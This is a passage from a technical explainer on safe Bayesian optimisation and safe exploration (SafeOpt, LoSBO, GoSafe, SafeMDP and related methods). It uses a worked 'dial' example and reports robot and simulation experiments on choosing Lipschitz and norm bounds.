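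3. List the potential *maximisers*. These are the certified settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound on performance in the certified set.
4. List the potential *expanders*. These are the certified settings x where a margin as high as u(x) would certify at least one new setting.
5. Among the maximisers and expanders, try the setting with the widest interval, and add the new reading to the data.

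The second step repeats the dial calculation, using l(x) instead of an exact reading. The original SafeOpt uses one function for both performance and safety, so performance itself has to stay above a threshold. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendation and on therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. In Fiedler and colleagues' description of such treatments, the function measures the patient's comfort and its inputs are the treatment settings.

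The whole-number dial shows what the expanders are for. Assume for simplicity that readings are exact and the intervals come from L = 2 alone. After the reading of 6 at setting 0, the margin at 1 lies between 4 and 8, at 2 between 2 and 10, and at 3 between 0 and 12. All three settings are expanders, because a margin at the top of any one interval would certify setting 4. Setting 3 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it and reads 3. That certifies setting 4 and lowers the upper bounds at 1 and 2 to 7 and 5, too low for either to certify setting 5. Only setting 4 is still an expander. SafeOpt tries 4 and then 5, after which no expanders remain, and it finishes without trying 1 or 2.

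On the dial, the most profitable certified setting is always at the edge, so a learner that only looked for high earnings would have taken the same route. On other problems, such a learner can miss the best safe point. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) shows a one-dimensional problem in which the most promising certified points lie at the left edge of the certified set, while the best safe point lies beyond the right edge. A learner that measures only where the current optimum might be keeps returning to the left edge. It never measures at the right edge, because points there have almost no chance of being the optimum, so it never finds out what lies beyond.

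### The best reachable point

What SafeOpt can find depends on where it starts. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) state its target exactly in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. Suppose the learner knows the margins in a set S to within ε. It can then add to S every action a for which some a′ in S satisfies

g(a′) − ε − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0.

Repeating this until nothing changes gives the *reachable set*, and the best action in it is the *reachable optimum*. For ε = 0.5, the reachable set on the continuous dial runs from 0 up to 5.5, which the learner approaches but never reaches. On the whole-number dial, the sequence is 0, 2, 3, 4, stopping one click earlier than with exact readings.

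Their theorem applies to a finite list of actions, with β chosen as the theory requires. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never tries an action that violates the constraint and, after a finite number of trials, recommends an action that performs within ε of the reachable optimum. The bound on the number of trials grows with the size of the reachable set, and halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four.

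The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will find the best safe action. Suppose the machine vibrates dangerously between settings 6 and 8 but runs safely again from 8 to 10. The reachable set still ends at 6. A correct Lipschitz bound can certify setting 9 from setting 5 only if the margin at 5 rules out a violation anywhere within 4 units, and the unsafe settings between 6 and 8 are within that distance. Although a better value of L let the learner skip the missing settings on the damaged dial, no correct value lets it skip unsafe ones. The learner on the vibrating dial therefore makes 4 units of money less per round than it would at the best safe setting, for as long as it runs, while fully meeting the theorem's standard for success.

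The theorem also does not bound the regret during learning. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) prove such a bound in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* for a different algorithm, SGP-UCB, which needs no Lipschitz constant. It plays random actions from the initial safe set for a fixed number of rounds, then always takes the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward. Its regret, measured against the best action with a margin of at least ε, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

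The proof requires the first phase to last until the best action is certified, so readings from the initial safe set alone must reduce the uncertainty σ at the best action to ε/(2β). In the model behind the table above, unlimited readings at setting 0 would still leave σ at about 4.4 at setting 6, so the condition could not be met on that dial. SafeOpt can start from setting 0 alone because it takes new readings as it advances.

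### Several constraints on a real quadrotor

Safety often has to be measured separately from performance. For example, a drone controller can follow its course closely while shaking the drone to pieces. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended SafeOpt to handle any number of separate constraints. Their learner keeps one set of bounds for performance and one for each constraint. It certifies an action only if, under these bounds, the action meets every constraint, and it tries the candidate with the greatest uncertainty in performance or any single constraint.

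They also dropped the Lipschitz constant in practice, because it is hard to specify, and certified an action whenever its lower bounds were at or above zero, as in the table. The safety proof still holds after this change, but it becomes difficult to prove that the learner explores the whole reachable set. They fixed the kernel's parameters before the experiments rather than refitting them to the data. A refitted model can produce intervals that miss the true function, and the learner's safety depends on those intervals.

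They tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. In the first experiment, the learner tuned two parameters of a controller that had to move the drone by one metre. The allowed range deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The starting controller was stable but slow, and the only constraint was that no trial should perform significantly worse than it did. In 30 trials, the learner tried no unsafe parameters and found a fast, smooth controller.

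The second experiment used a more complicated controller and measured performance by the tracking error alone. With only that error constrained, the learner tried increasingly aggressive controllers, which amplified the measurement noise. The drone crashed badly and the team stopped the run. They then added a second constraint, that the drone must never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second. This limit was tight, since the manoeuvre is hard to perform below 0.4. The learner now stopped expanding the safe region before it violated either constraint, and it improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

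In the last experiments, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre. The learner treated speed as a *context*, an outside condition that affects the margins but that it does not tune. Since similar speeds have similar margins, the learner could use readings at 1 metre per second to certify some parameters at slightly higher speeds. The team always chose the highest speed for which the learner had already certified safe parameters, and went from 1 to 1.8 metres per second without a violation. The method needs at least one certified action in each context. Without one, it has to stop and request an expert's input.

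These flights show that the approach can work on hardware with a few dozen trials. They don't test the theorem, because β was fixed at 2.

### Choosing trials by what they reveal

SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest interval, but the most uncertain candidate isn't always the most useful one to measure. Suppose the sensor on the dial works well at setting 2 and badly at setting 3. The margin at 3 stays uncertain for a long time, so SafeOpt keeps measuring it, although each reading adds very little.

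Bottero and colleagues choose trials by how much information they expect to gain. For any setting z, the model gives a probability that z is unsafe. The entropy of the yes/no question "is z safe?" is 0 when the answer is certain and is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when the probability is one half. In the table above, setting 3 has a 4% chance of being unsafe and an entropy of 0.16. Setting 6 has a 25% chance and an entropy of 0.57.

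For each certified x and each z in the range, the learner calculates how much a reading at x would, on average, reduce its entropy about whether z is safe. The reduction is small if the learner already knows whether z is safe, if x is too far from z to be informative, or if the sensor at x is too noisy. The learner also calculates how much a reading at x would reveal about the best achievable performance. Both quantities are in the same units, so the learner can compare them and measure at the x where the larger of the two is highest.

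The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a finite list of actions. Like SafeOpt, it still needs a β that makes the intervals correct in order to be safe. Bottero and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their learner never violates the constraint and learns the value of the reachable optimum to any desired precision. They define the reachable set through the Gaussian process itself, as all the actions that any model with correct and sufficiently narrow intervals would eventually certify as safe.

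### Following the slope

Methods that map the margins over the whole range need much more computation when there are many parameters. A grid with 100 values for each of two parameters has 10,000 points, and one for six parameters has a trillion. Usmanova and colleagues add that the number of readings can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and that the computing time for the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings.

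LineBO, one response to this problem, runs SafeOpt along a single line at a time, then picks a new line through the best point found so far. Usmanova and colleagues found that it performs poorly when the optimum lies on the safety limit. Near the limit, only a narrow range of directions is both safe and an improvement, and finding one of these directions gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

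Their own method, LB-SGD, does not build a map at all. At each step it uses only the margin at the current point and the slopes of the margin and the performance there. It adds to the performance a *log barrier*, a term that falls to minus infinity at the limit. On the dial the learner would maximise

x + η · ln(g(x)) = x + η · ln(6 − x),

where η is a small positive number that the designer chooses. The maximum is at x = 6 − η, which is 5 for η = 1 and 5.9 for η = 0.1. The learner can climb towards it without knowing the formula for g. The slope of the expression is the slope of the earnings plus η times the slope of the margin divided by the margin, and it can estimate each of these where it stands.

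The barrier alone does not make this safe, because a long step could jump straight over it. LB-SGD therefore limits each step so that at least half of the present margin is left afterwards. If α is a cautious estimate of the margin, θ is the estimated rate at which it changes in the direction of travel, and M is a known bound on how fast that rate can itself change, the step may be no longer than

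α / (2|θ| + √(αM)).

At setting 0 on the dial, α is 6 and |θ| is 1. If the learner knows that the margin is a straight line (M = 0), its first step can be 3 units. If it can assume only M = 1, the step can be at most 1.35 units. Since no step uses more than half of the margin, the margin never reaches zero. Usmanova and colleagues prove that all the trials are safe with high probability if the learner starts at a point with a known positive margin.

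Often the learner can't measure slopes and has to estimate them by trying points close to the current one. These trials must also be safe, so LB-SGD sets a small distance based on the margin and tries points at that distance in random directions. Drawing the points from a normal distribution, a common alternative, would occasionally put one far away in the unsafe region.

LB-SGD needs many readings. In its convergence proof, the permitted error of the margin estimate shrinks with the square of the margin, so halving the margin requires sixteen times as many readings per step. For convex problems, which have no false optima, the total number of readings needed for accuracy ε with d parameters grows like d²/ε⁶, up to logarithms. This is about 1/ε³ times as many as comparable methods need when they know the constraints in advance. On other problems, LB-SGD finds only a point that no small step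 would improve. If earnings rose, dipped and rose again along the dial, LB-SGD could settle on the first peak, whereas SafeOpt would continue to the second as long as the settings in between were safe.

In exchange, the number of parameters matters much less for LB-SGD. On a simple test problem with two, three and four parameters, SafeOpt took 4, 114 and 213 seconds on average, even with a faster approximate version for three and four parameters. LB-SGD took less than a second each time. Usmanova and colleagues also used LB-SGD to train a policy with about 588,400 parameters for simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They started with an easier task that had a larger goal area, then switched to a smaller one. LB-SGD kept the expected cost within its limit after the switch, while the standard method it replaced went over the limit and had to readjust. LB-SGD's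 final policies earned slightly less reward. The safety theorem did not apply because the slopes came from a learned model of the environment and were biased.

### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt treats a trial as over as soon as the learner chooses an action. But many trials last several seconds, and the danger builds up while they run. If the limit on the vibrating dial were a temperature that took a minute to rise, the learner could turn the dial to 9, watch the thermometer and go back to 3 in time. It might then discover that 9 is safe. This would not work if settings in the gap damaged the machine instantly, or if turning the dial back no longer helped once the machine was hot.

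Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into an algorithm in *GoSafe*. Here an action is a control policy for a robot, and the learner can observe the robot's state during a trial. GoSafe has three stages:

1. It runs ordinary SafeOpt over policies, always starting the robot from the same state, until it can neither expand the certified set nor improve its estimate of the best policy.
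2. It varies the starting state as well and learns from which states each certified policy keeps the robot safe. The result is a set of states in which the learner has a known backup.
3. It tries policies it has *not* certified, from anywhere in the range. As soon as the robot reaches the border of the set of states that have a backup, the learner switches to a policy certified for that state.

If an uncertified policy completes its trial without an intervention, it joins the certified set, and the learner goes back to the first two stages to explore the region around it. An intervention doesn't prove that the policy was unsafe, so GoSafe keeps a list of interrupted trials and allows them again once the set of states with a backup has grown enough.

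Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven rotating arm has to keep upright. The learner tuned two parameters, and both the arm and the pole had to stay within 90 degrees of their reference positions. It spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second before starting the third, a global search. Most trials in the global search ended early with a switch to the backup, but the learner found a second safe region, separate from the first, with a slightly better controller than any SafeOpt could reach. They ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell.

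For comparison, they ran a standard method that discourages violations but allows them. It found a similarly good controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Avoiding those failures on this pendulum took more than 100 extra trials. A fall did little harm to this machine, but they note that so many failures would severely damage a more fragile robot.

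Like SafeOpt's, GoSafe's safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, although the pendulum experiment used a fixed β of 3. GoSafe finds the best safe policy overall only if, while that policy runs, the robot never touches the border of the largest set of states for which the learner can find a backup. If a policy is safe but briefly takes the robot outside that set, GoSafe interrupts it every time and never certifies it. The learner also has to detect that the robot is approaching the border early enough to act. The pendulum sent measurements only 50 times per second, so Baumann and colleagues switched to the backup while the lower bound on the margin was still positive.

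## When the assumed smoothness is wrong

The certified set is guaranteed safe only if the assumed bound on how fast the margin can change is correct. Suppose the manufacturer of the dial guarantees L = 0.5, but the true rate is 1. The first reading, 6 at setting 0, then implies a margin of at least 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 at setting 10, which certifies the whole range. Since higher settings earn more, the learner may jump straight to 10, where the true margin is −4. A smaller error in L leads to a smaller violation. With L = 0.9, the learner would go to 6.67 and exceed the limit by 0.67.

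Suppose the manufacturer is too cautious and guarantees only L = 6, and the dial clicks at whole numbers. The reading at 0 certifies setting 1. The margin there is 5, which certifies settings up to 1.83, but the next click is at 2, so the learner stays at 1 forever. It never violates the constraint, but it loses 5 units of money per round.

A badly chosen constant can't be fixed here in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one that works, because the trials themselves must be safe and their safety depends on the constant. Readings at safe settings can refute a bound, but no number of them can confirm it. If the learner with L = 0.5 happened to try setting 1 first, it would read 5, and the drop of 1 over one unit would show that L is too small. But on another machine, the margin might fall by 0.5 per unit up to setting 4, where it is still 4, and then by 4 per unit, reaching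 zero at 5. Readings from 0 to 4 would all be consistent with a rate of 0.5. A learner that doubled this estimate to be careful would certify setting 8, where the margin is −12.

### How complicated the margin may be

With noisy readings, SafeOpt also depends on B, which is harder to choose than L. B appears in the formula for β and bounds the margin function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how complicated a function is under a given kernel.

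A kernel k gives each setting its own bump, which is highest at that setting and fades with distance. Weighted sums of bumps, f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …, make up the functions that the kernel can describe, together with their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A steep drop requires large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring bumps, which give the function a large norm. With the kernel used for the previous section's table of lower bounds, any function that equals 6 at setting 0 has a norm of at least 1.2. If the function falls to 5 at setting 1, the minimum norm is 1.5. If it drops to 0 there, the minimum is 6.1.

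When readings have no noise, β equals the norm bound B, so B sets how many standard deviations the learner leaves between its best guess and the worst case. In that table, the learner would also have certified setting 3 with a β of 1.5 instead of 2, and would have excluded setting 2 with a β of 3.

An engineer can often say how fast a temperature or a force might change when someone turns a dial, but the norm has no such everyday meaning. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of the curve sin(2πx) under three kernels of one common family as 4.5, 21 and 65. The function |x| never changes at a rate greater than 1, yet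 its norm is 1.5 under the first kernel and infinite under the other two, which can't describe its kink.

### Testing the rule of thumb

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2, a constant that programmers commonly use, on 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets produced intervals that failed to contain the function at some point. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the intervals rarely failed for some functions and usually failed for others.

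A confidence interval that misses the true value does no harm unless the learner acts on it, so SafeOpt was also run with β = 2 to see how often violations occurred. On the worst of the 100 test functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included a violation. The average across all 100 functions was 3.95% of runs.

They then replaced the rule of thumb with a valid formula for β, set δ = 0.01 and varied the norm bound B. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function violated the safety constraint, whereas the guarantee would have allowed about 100. The table gives the results for all 100 functions. The last column shows the learner's progress after 20 trials, as a fraction of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's maximum. The last row is for LoSBO, an algorithm that doesn't use the norm for safety.

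| Safety rule | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

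The average for B = 2.5 is below the promised 1%, but that doesn't protect someone whose only machine has the bad margin function. Raising B as a precaution has the same effect as setting L = 6 on the whole-number dial. With B at twice the true norm, two runs in three never got started, and even with B at the true norm, almost a third didn't. The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a kernel that assumed correlations reaching four times too far, it violated the constraint again.

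Fixed values of β have nevertheless worked on real machines, including the quadrotor and the pendulum described earlier. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says that such shortcuts often void the guarantee but may still make a learner usefully cautious. That defence is fair if a few failures are acceptable, but otherwise a designer who finds a good β by trial and error also has to count the failures that occur during the search.

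### Safety from the slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, is Fiedler and colleagues' own answer. It certifies a setting x′ if, at some setting x that it has already tried, the reading y satisfies

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short. The true margin at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by no more than L · |x − x′| between x and x′. If a learner on the dial knows that L = 2 and E = 0.5 and reads 5.8 at setting 0, it can certify the settings up to 2.65.

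If L and E are correct, LoSBO is guaranteed never to violate the constraint, not just with high probability. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the certified settings, but a bad model can now only slow the search. The designer can therefore adjust β freely, even during a run.

Noise can still cause false alarms. At setting 5.8 the true margin is 0.2, and an error of −0.5 would produce a reading of −0.3. An operator might mistake that for a violation and stop the machine. Using 2E instead of E in the rule prevents this, because every newly certified setting then has a margin of at least E. Fiedler and colleagues used 2E in their experiments, and LoSBO still came closer to the maximum than SafeOpt did with the true norm.

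These experiments don't show how LoSBO performs when the assumed slope is wrong, because its designers calculated L from each test function and added 10%. On the dial with L = 0.5, LoSBO would go to 10 just as SafeOpt would. LoSBO also makes a stricter assumption about noise than SafeOpt does. It requires a limit on the size of the error, which normally distributed noise doesn't have. There is no proof that LoSBO explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to in unusual cases, though they never saw this happen. They also describe a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that needs no grid of settings, so it can't get stuck at one click because L is too large.

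LoSBO solves the problem only if someone knows the slope bound L; otherwise it replaces one unknown with another. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope and noise bounds are usually unknown too, and that estimating the slope is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge each case. The objection is right about estimation from data, as the machine with the sudden drop at setting 4 shows. But a person who knows the machine can at least dispute a claim that its margin never falls by more than 2 per unit, which nobody could do for a norm of 10.

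### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to determine B from the readings, but finite data give only a lower bound. Under the earlier kernel, readings of 6 at setting 0 and 5 at setting 1 imply that the norm is at least 1.5. They are also compatible with any larger norm, because the function could vary by any amount at settings not yet measured.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) fills this gap by estimating the function's norm from the readings. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the norm. The algorithm also generates many random functions that pass through the readings so far (up to the noise) and averages their norms. It raises the prediction if it is below this average plus a statistical allowance. This minimum falls as readings accumulate. For a function with a true norm of 1, it was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20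 and 1.71 after 50.

This B exceeds the true norm with high probability if the true norm is no larger than the random functions' expected norm. But the designer decides how to generate the random functions, including the maximum weight on their bumps. Tokmak and colleagues note that the condition can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the maximum weight is small. PACSBO tuned a real pendulum without a failure over 15 readings, but it had no proof of safety at that stage.

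The 2025 paper supplied one and replaced the average with a value near the top of the range. In its experiments, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions and takes roughly the 80th largest norm, or the neural network's prediction if that is higher. The theorem then gives, with 99% confidence, a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 that the whole run is free of violations. Violations could therefore occur in up to about one run in nine, compared with one in a hundred for SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 and a correct norm.

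In a test on 200 functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. On a function with a norm of 5, the algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. SafeOpt violated the constraint with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was too slow to find the optimum in the available trials. But Tokmak and colleagues also built these test functions from random bumps, which suits their central assumption that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that a real machine has one fixed function that nobody drew at random, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the machine. If the designer's random functions rarely include sudden drops, the estimate will be too low for a machine whose function has one.

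Such drops are plausible near the safety limit, where they do the most harm. A function is often much rougher in the unsafe region than in the safe one. To reduce excess caution, the 2025 algorithm therefore also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate the difference in roughness with a system that multiplies its state by a constant a at every step. At a = 0.9999 the state slowly shrinks, and at a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. The behaviour changes at the safety limit itself, and readings from the safe side may give little warning.

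Wenzel and colleagues have since given norm estimation a firmer mathematical basis. They fit the simplest possible function through points on a coarse grid, then on progressively finer grids. For certain kernels, theory predicts how fast the norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm, so they can extrapolate to the limit. For sin(2πx) under the smoothest of the three kernels, their two methods gave estimates of 64.73 and 65.03, and the true norm is 64.69. The second method aims for an upper bound, and its estimate was too low in only one of the 16 cases with a known norm, by about 0.002%.

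The method requires exact readings on a dense grid over the whole range, up to 513 points in one dimension, and every reading must be safe to take. That suits the paper's control engineering example, where the unknown function is the output of a slow computer program and sampling it endangers nothing. On the dial, the learner would have to visit setting 10 before learning which settings are safe.

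Other recent work still assumes a known norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) relaxes the usual assumptions about noise but not this one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a known bound B, on the grounds that a learner with no assumptions about the structure of its environment can't certify any policy.

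### Accepting a fixed share of violations

A learner needs no smoothness assumption if it is allowed to break the constraint occasionally. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the designer choose a tolerated share of violations, α, which can be small but not zero. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, runs SafeOpt but adjusts β after every trial based on the number of violations so far.

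It keeps a running score that rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial:

new score = old score + η · (v − α′),

where v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustments, and α′ is a target slightly stricter than α. A score of 0 or less gives β = 0, so the learner trusts its best guess completely. As the score rises towards 1, β grows without limit. At 1 or above, the learner may use only its initial safe set.

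Suppose the designer allows violations in 30% of 50 trials and sets η = 2. If the score starts at 0, α′ is about 0.28. A violation then raises the score to 1.45, which sends the learner back to its initial safe set. After one safe trial, the score is 0.90 and β is 1.6. After a second, the score is 0.35 and β is 0.45. After a third, the score is below zero and the learner explores as freely as before. These forced retreats keep the total to at most 15 violations whatever the margin function looks like, even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong.

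Zhang and colleagues compared SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP using a deliberately wrong kernel. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, broke the constraint in more than 30% of its trials for a significant part of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below 30% throughout and reached 97.5% of the optimum, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, tolerating violations improved performance only slightly. SafeOpt reached about 83% of the optimum in 20 trials without a violation, and SAFE-BOCP, with a tolerance of 10%, reached 84.5%.

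SAFE-BOCP still needs an initial safe set to fall back on, and it must be able to detect when it has violated the constraint. If the readings are noisy, it counts any reading below a positive threshold as a violation, and choosing that threshold requires a bound on how likely large errors are. The guarantee on the share of violations then holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The score also ignores how serious a violation is, so turning the dial to 10 counts the same as turning it to 6.1. In one of Zhang and colleagues' applications, film recommendation, a violation is a film that the user rates below 4 out of 5, and a few of those do no lasting harm. But with the dial, the first violation may break the machine, and it would then be too late to return to setting 0.

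## When actions have lasting consequences

With the dial, the learner's earlier choices don't limit what it can do now. It can go from 3 back to 0 in any round.

A car on ice is different. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second on a narrow road, 20 metres from a barrier, and its brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second every second. It needs 50 metres to stop, so the driver can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car is still on the road and appears to have room to spare.

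The margin in the present state therefore doesn't show whether the state is safe to enter, because the learner must also be able to keep every later state within the limits. Yang and colleagues call a set of state-action pairs a *feasible zone* if every state in it meets the constraint and every action in it leads only to states where the zone contains a further action. A learner that stays inside the zone can continue safely forever. The *maximum feasible zone* is the union of all feasible zones.

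In one of their test problems, a cart has a whole-number speed and a whole-number position on a track that runs from −20 to 20. At each step the cart moves by its speed, and the learner can change the speed by at most 2. At position 14 with speed 4, full braking takes the cart to 18 and then to 20, where it stops. At position 15 with the same speed, the cart is still within the limits, but even full braking takes it to 19 and then to 21, which is off the track.

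A program can find all the doomed states by working backwards from the violations. Yang and colleagues repeatedly apply the equation

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · max over x′ of min over u′ of G(x′, u′),

where c(x) is 1 if state x violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The maximum covers every state x′ that action u might lead to, and the minimum covers the learner's next actions u′. If the worst case ends in a violation after N steps, G equals γ to the power N. With γ = 0.9, full braking at position 15 and speed 4 has a value of 0.81. The pairs with a value of exactly 0 make up the maximum feasible zone.

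### A safe way back

A learner can stay safe but get stuck. For example, a rover that rolls into a flat-floored crater may drive around there indefinitely without harm, but if it can't climb out, it will learn nothing about the rest of the map.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore require a safe way back. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt to a learner that has to travel between a finite number of states. The learner knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't know the safety margins, which it measures with some noise as it goes. It keeps a set of accepted states and adds a new one only if three conditions hold:

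1. The margin at some accepted state is large enough to certify the new state, using the same Lipschitz rule as SafeOpt.
2. The learner can reach the new state in one step from an accepted state.
3. From the new state, a path through certified states leads back to the accepted set.

The way back may be long and may pass through certified states the learner has never visited. As in SafeOpt, the learner next measures at the potential expander with the widest interval, and it travels there by the shortest safe path.

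Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no state on any of these journeys violates the constraint. The learner also explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements. The safety guarantee applies to each state rather than to an average, and it depends on known, deterministic movements, a correct Lipschitz constant L and a correct norm bound B.

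SafeMDP was tested in simulation on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety limit was 25 degrees. The area contained a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and attempted no unsafe action.

Dropping either safety requirement made the method fail. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only for a way back drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action, because its movement model treated Mars as flat and so predicted that it could return from anywhere.

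The test had no violations, but the theorem did not guarantee this. Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed confidence setting that was less cautious than the theorem requires, and aimed for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to the one-metre resolution of the map.

Gaussian processes also make such methods slow once there are many readings. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the margin in a cell by averaging the readings taken within a distance λ of it. The margins of two cells that close together differ by at most Lλ, so the estimate is off by at most Lλ plus a term for noise. The algorithm stores running sums for each cell, and a new reading changes only the sums of nearby cells,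 so updates don't slow down as readings accumulate.

The drawback is that the Lλ part of the error never goes away. With the settings from their tests on a grid of 400 cells, the error bound is 0.33 after one nearby reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can't fall below 0.08. The learner is therefore more cautious and needs more readings than one that uses a Gaussian process.

CoLSafe-MDP is still much faster. On Martian terrain divided into 40 by 40 cells, its exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, a method that builds on SafeMDP. SNO-MDP violated the constraint once, and CoLSafe-MDP never did. Murali and colleagues prove, without a norm bound, that with probability at least 1 − δ their learner never enters an unsafe state. But the proof requires a correct L, and for the Martian terrain they reused the value from their tests on randomly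 generated grids, so the absence of violations there is also an observed result that the proof does not guarantee.

### The zone and the model grow together

The driver on ice knows where the barrier is but not how well the brakes work, so SafeMDP would not help. Yang and colleagues study this reverse case, in which the learner knows the limits but has only a list of possible next states for each action in each state.

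Suppose the learner on the track knows only that full braking reduces the speed by 1 or 2 per step. Stopping from speed 4 might then take 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units of track instead of 6, so the learner can't safely travel at that speed beyond position 10. At lower positions it can test the brakes safely. If they always reduce the speed by 2, and the learner can assume that they work similarly a little further along, it can extend its zone towards position 14.

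A better model thus gives a larger zone, and a larger zone provides data for a better model. Yang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called safe equilibrium exploration, which alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the maximum feasible zone under the present lists.
2. Try every action in the zone and record where it leads. Then remove from the other lists any next state that would contradict the known transitions, given a Lipschitz bound on how differently similar actions in similar states can turn out.

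They prove that the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends after finitely many rounds in what they call the *equilibrium* of safe exploration. At that point, the zone is as large as the lists allow, and data from the zone can't shorten the lists any further. This zone can be much smaller than the one a learner with a perfect model would find. They also prove that a maximum feasible zone can't grow unless data from inside it rule out some outcomes outside it. So some assumption about continuity is necessary, for the same reason that a learner on the damaged dial can't leave its safe set P\*.

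Under the conditions given earlier, the learner is certain to have zero violations, with no δ, provided the Lipschitz bound isn't too low. It also had none in experiments with the cart, a pendulum and a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle. But Yang and colleagues built the initial lists around the true next states, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when a list is wrong. The final zone covered all of the true maximum feasible zone for the cart, 96% for the unicycle and 52% for the pendulum.

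The assumed Lipschitz constant can sharply affect how much of the zone the learner finds. The table shows the results for the cart, where the true constant is 1.73.

| Assumed constant | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% did little harm, but one of 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the learner makes progress, without going below the true value. This advice is hard to follow because, as on the dial, safe data can't confirm a bound.

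Their algorithm also has to go through every combination of state and action. Removing every impossible outcome is computationally intractable in general, so they use a simpler check that compares pairs of transitions and may leave some impossible outcomes on the lists. The bound on computing time still grows with the cube of the number of combinations, which is 6,355 for the cart. Doubling the resolution of both position and speed would multiply the bound by at least 64.

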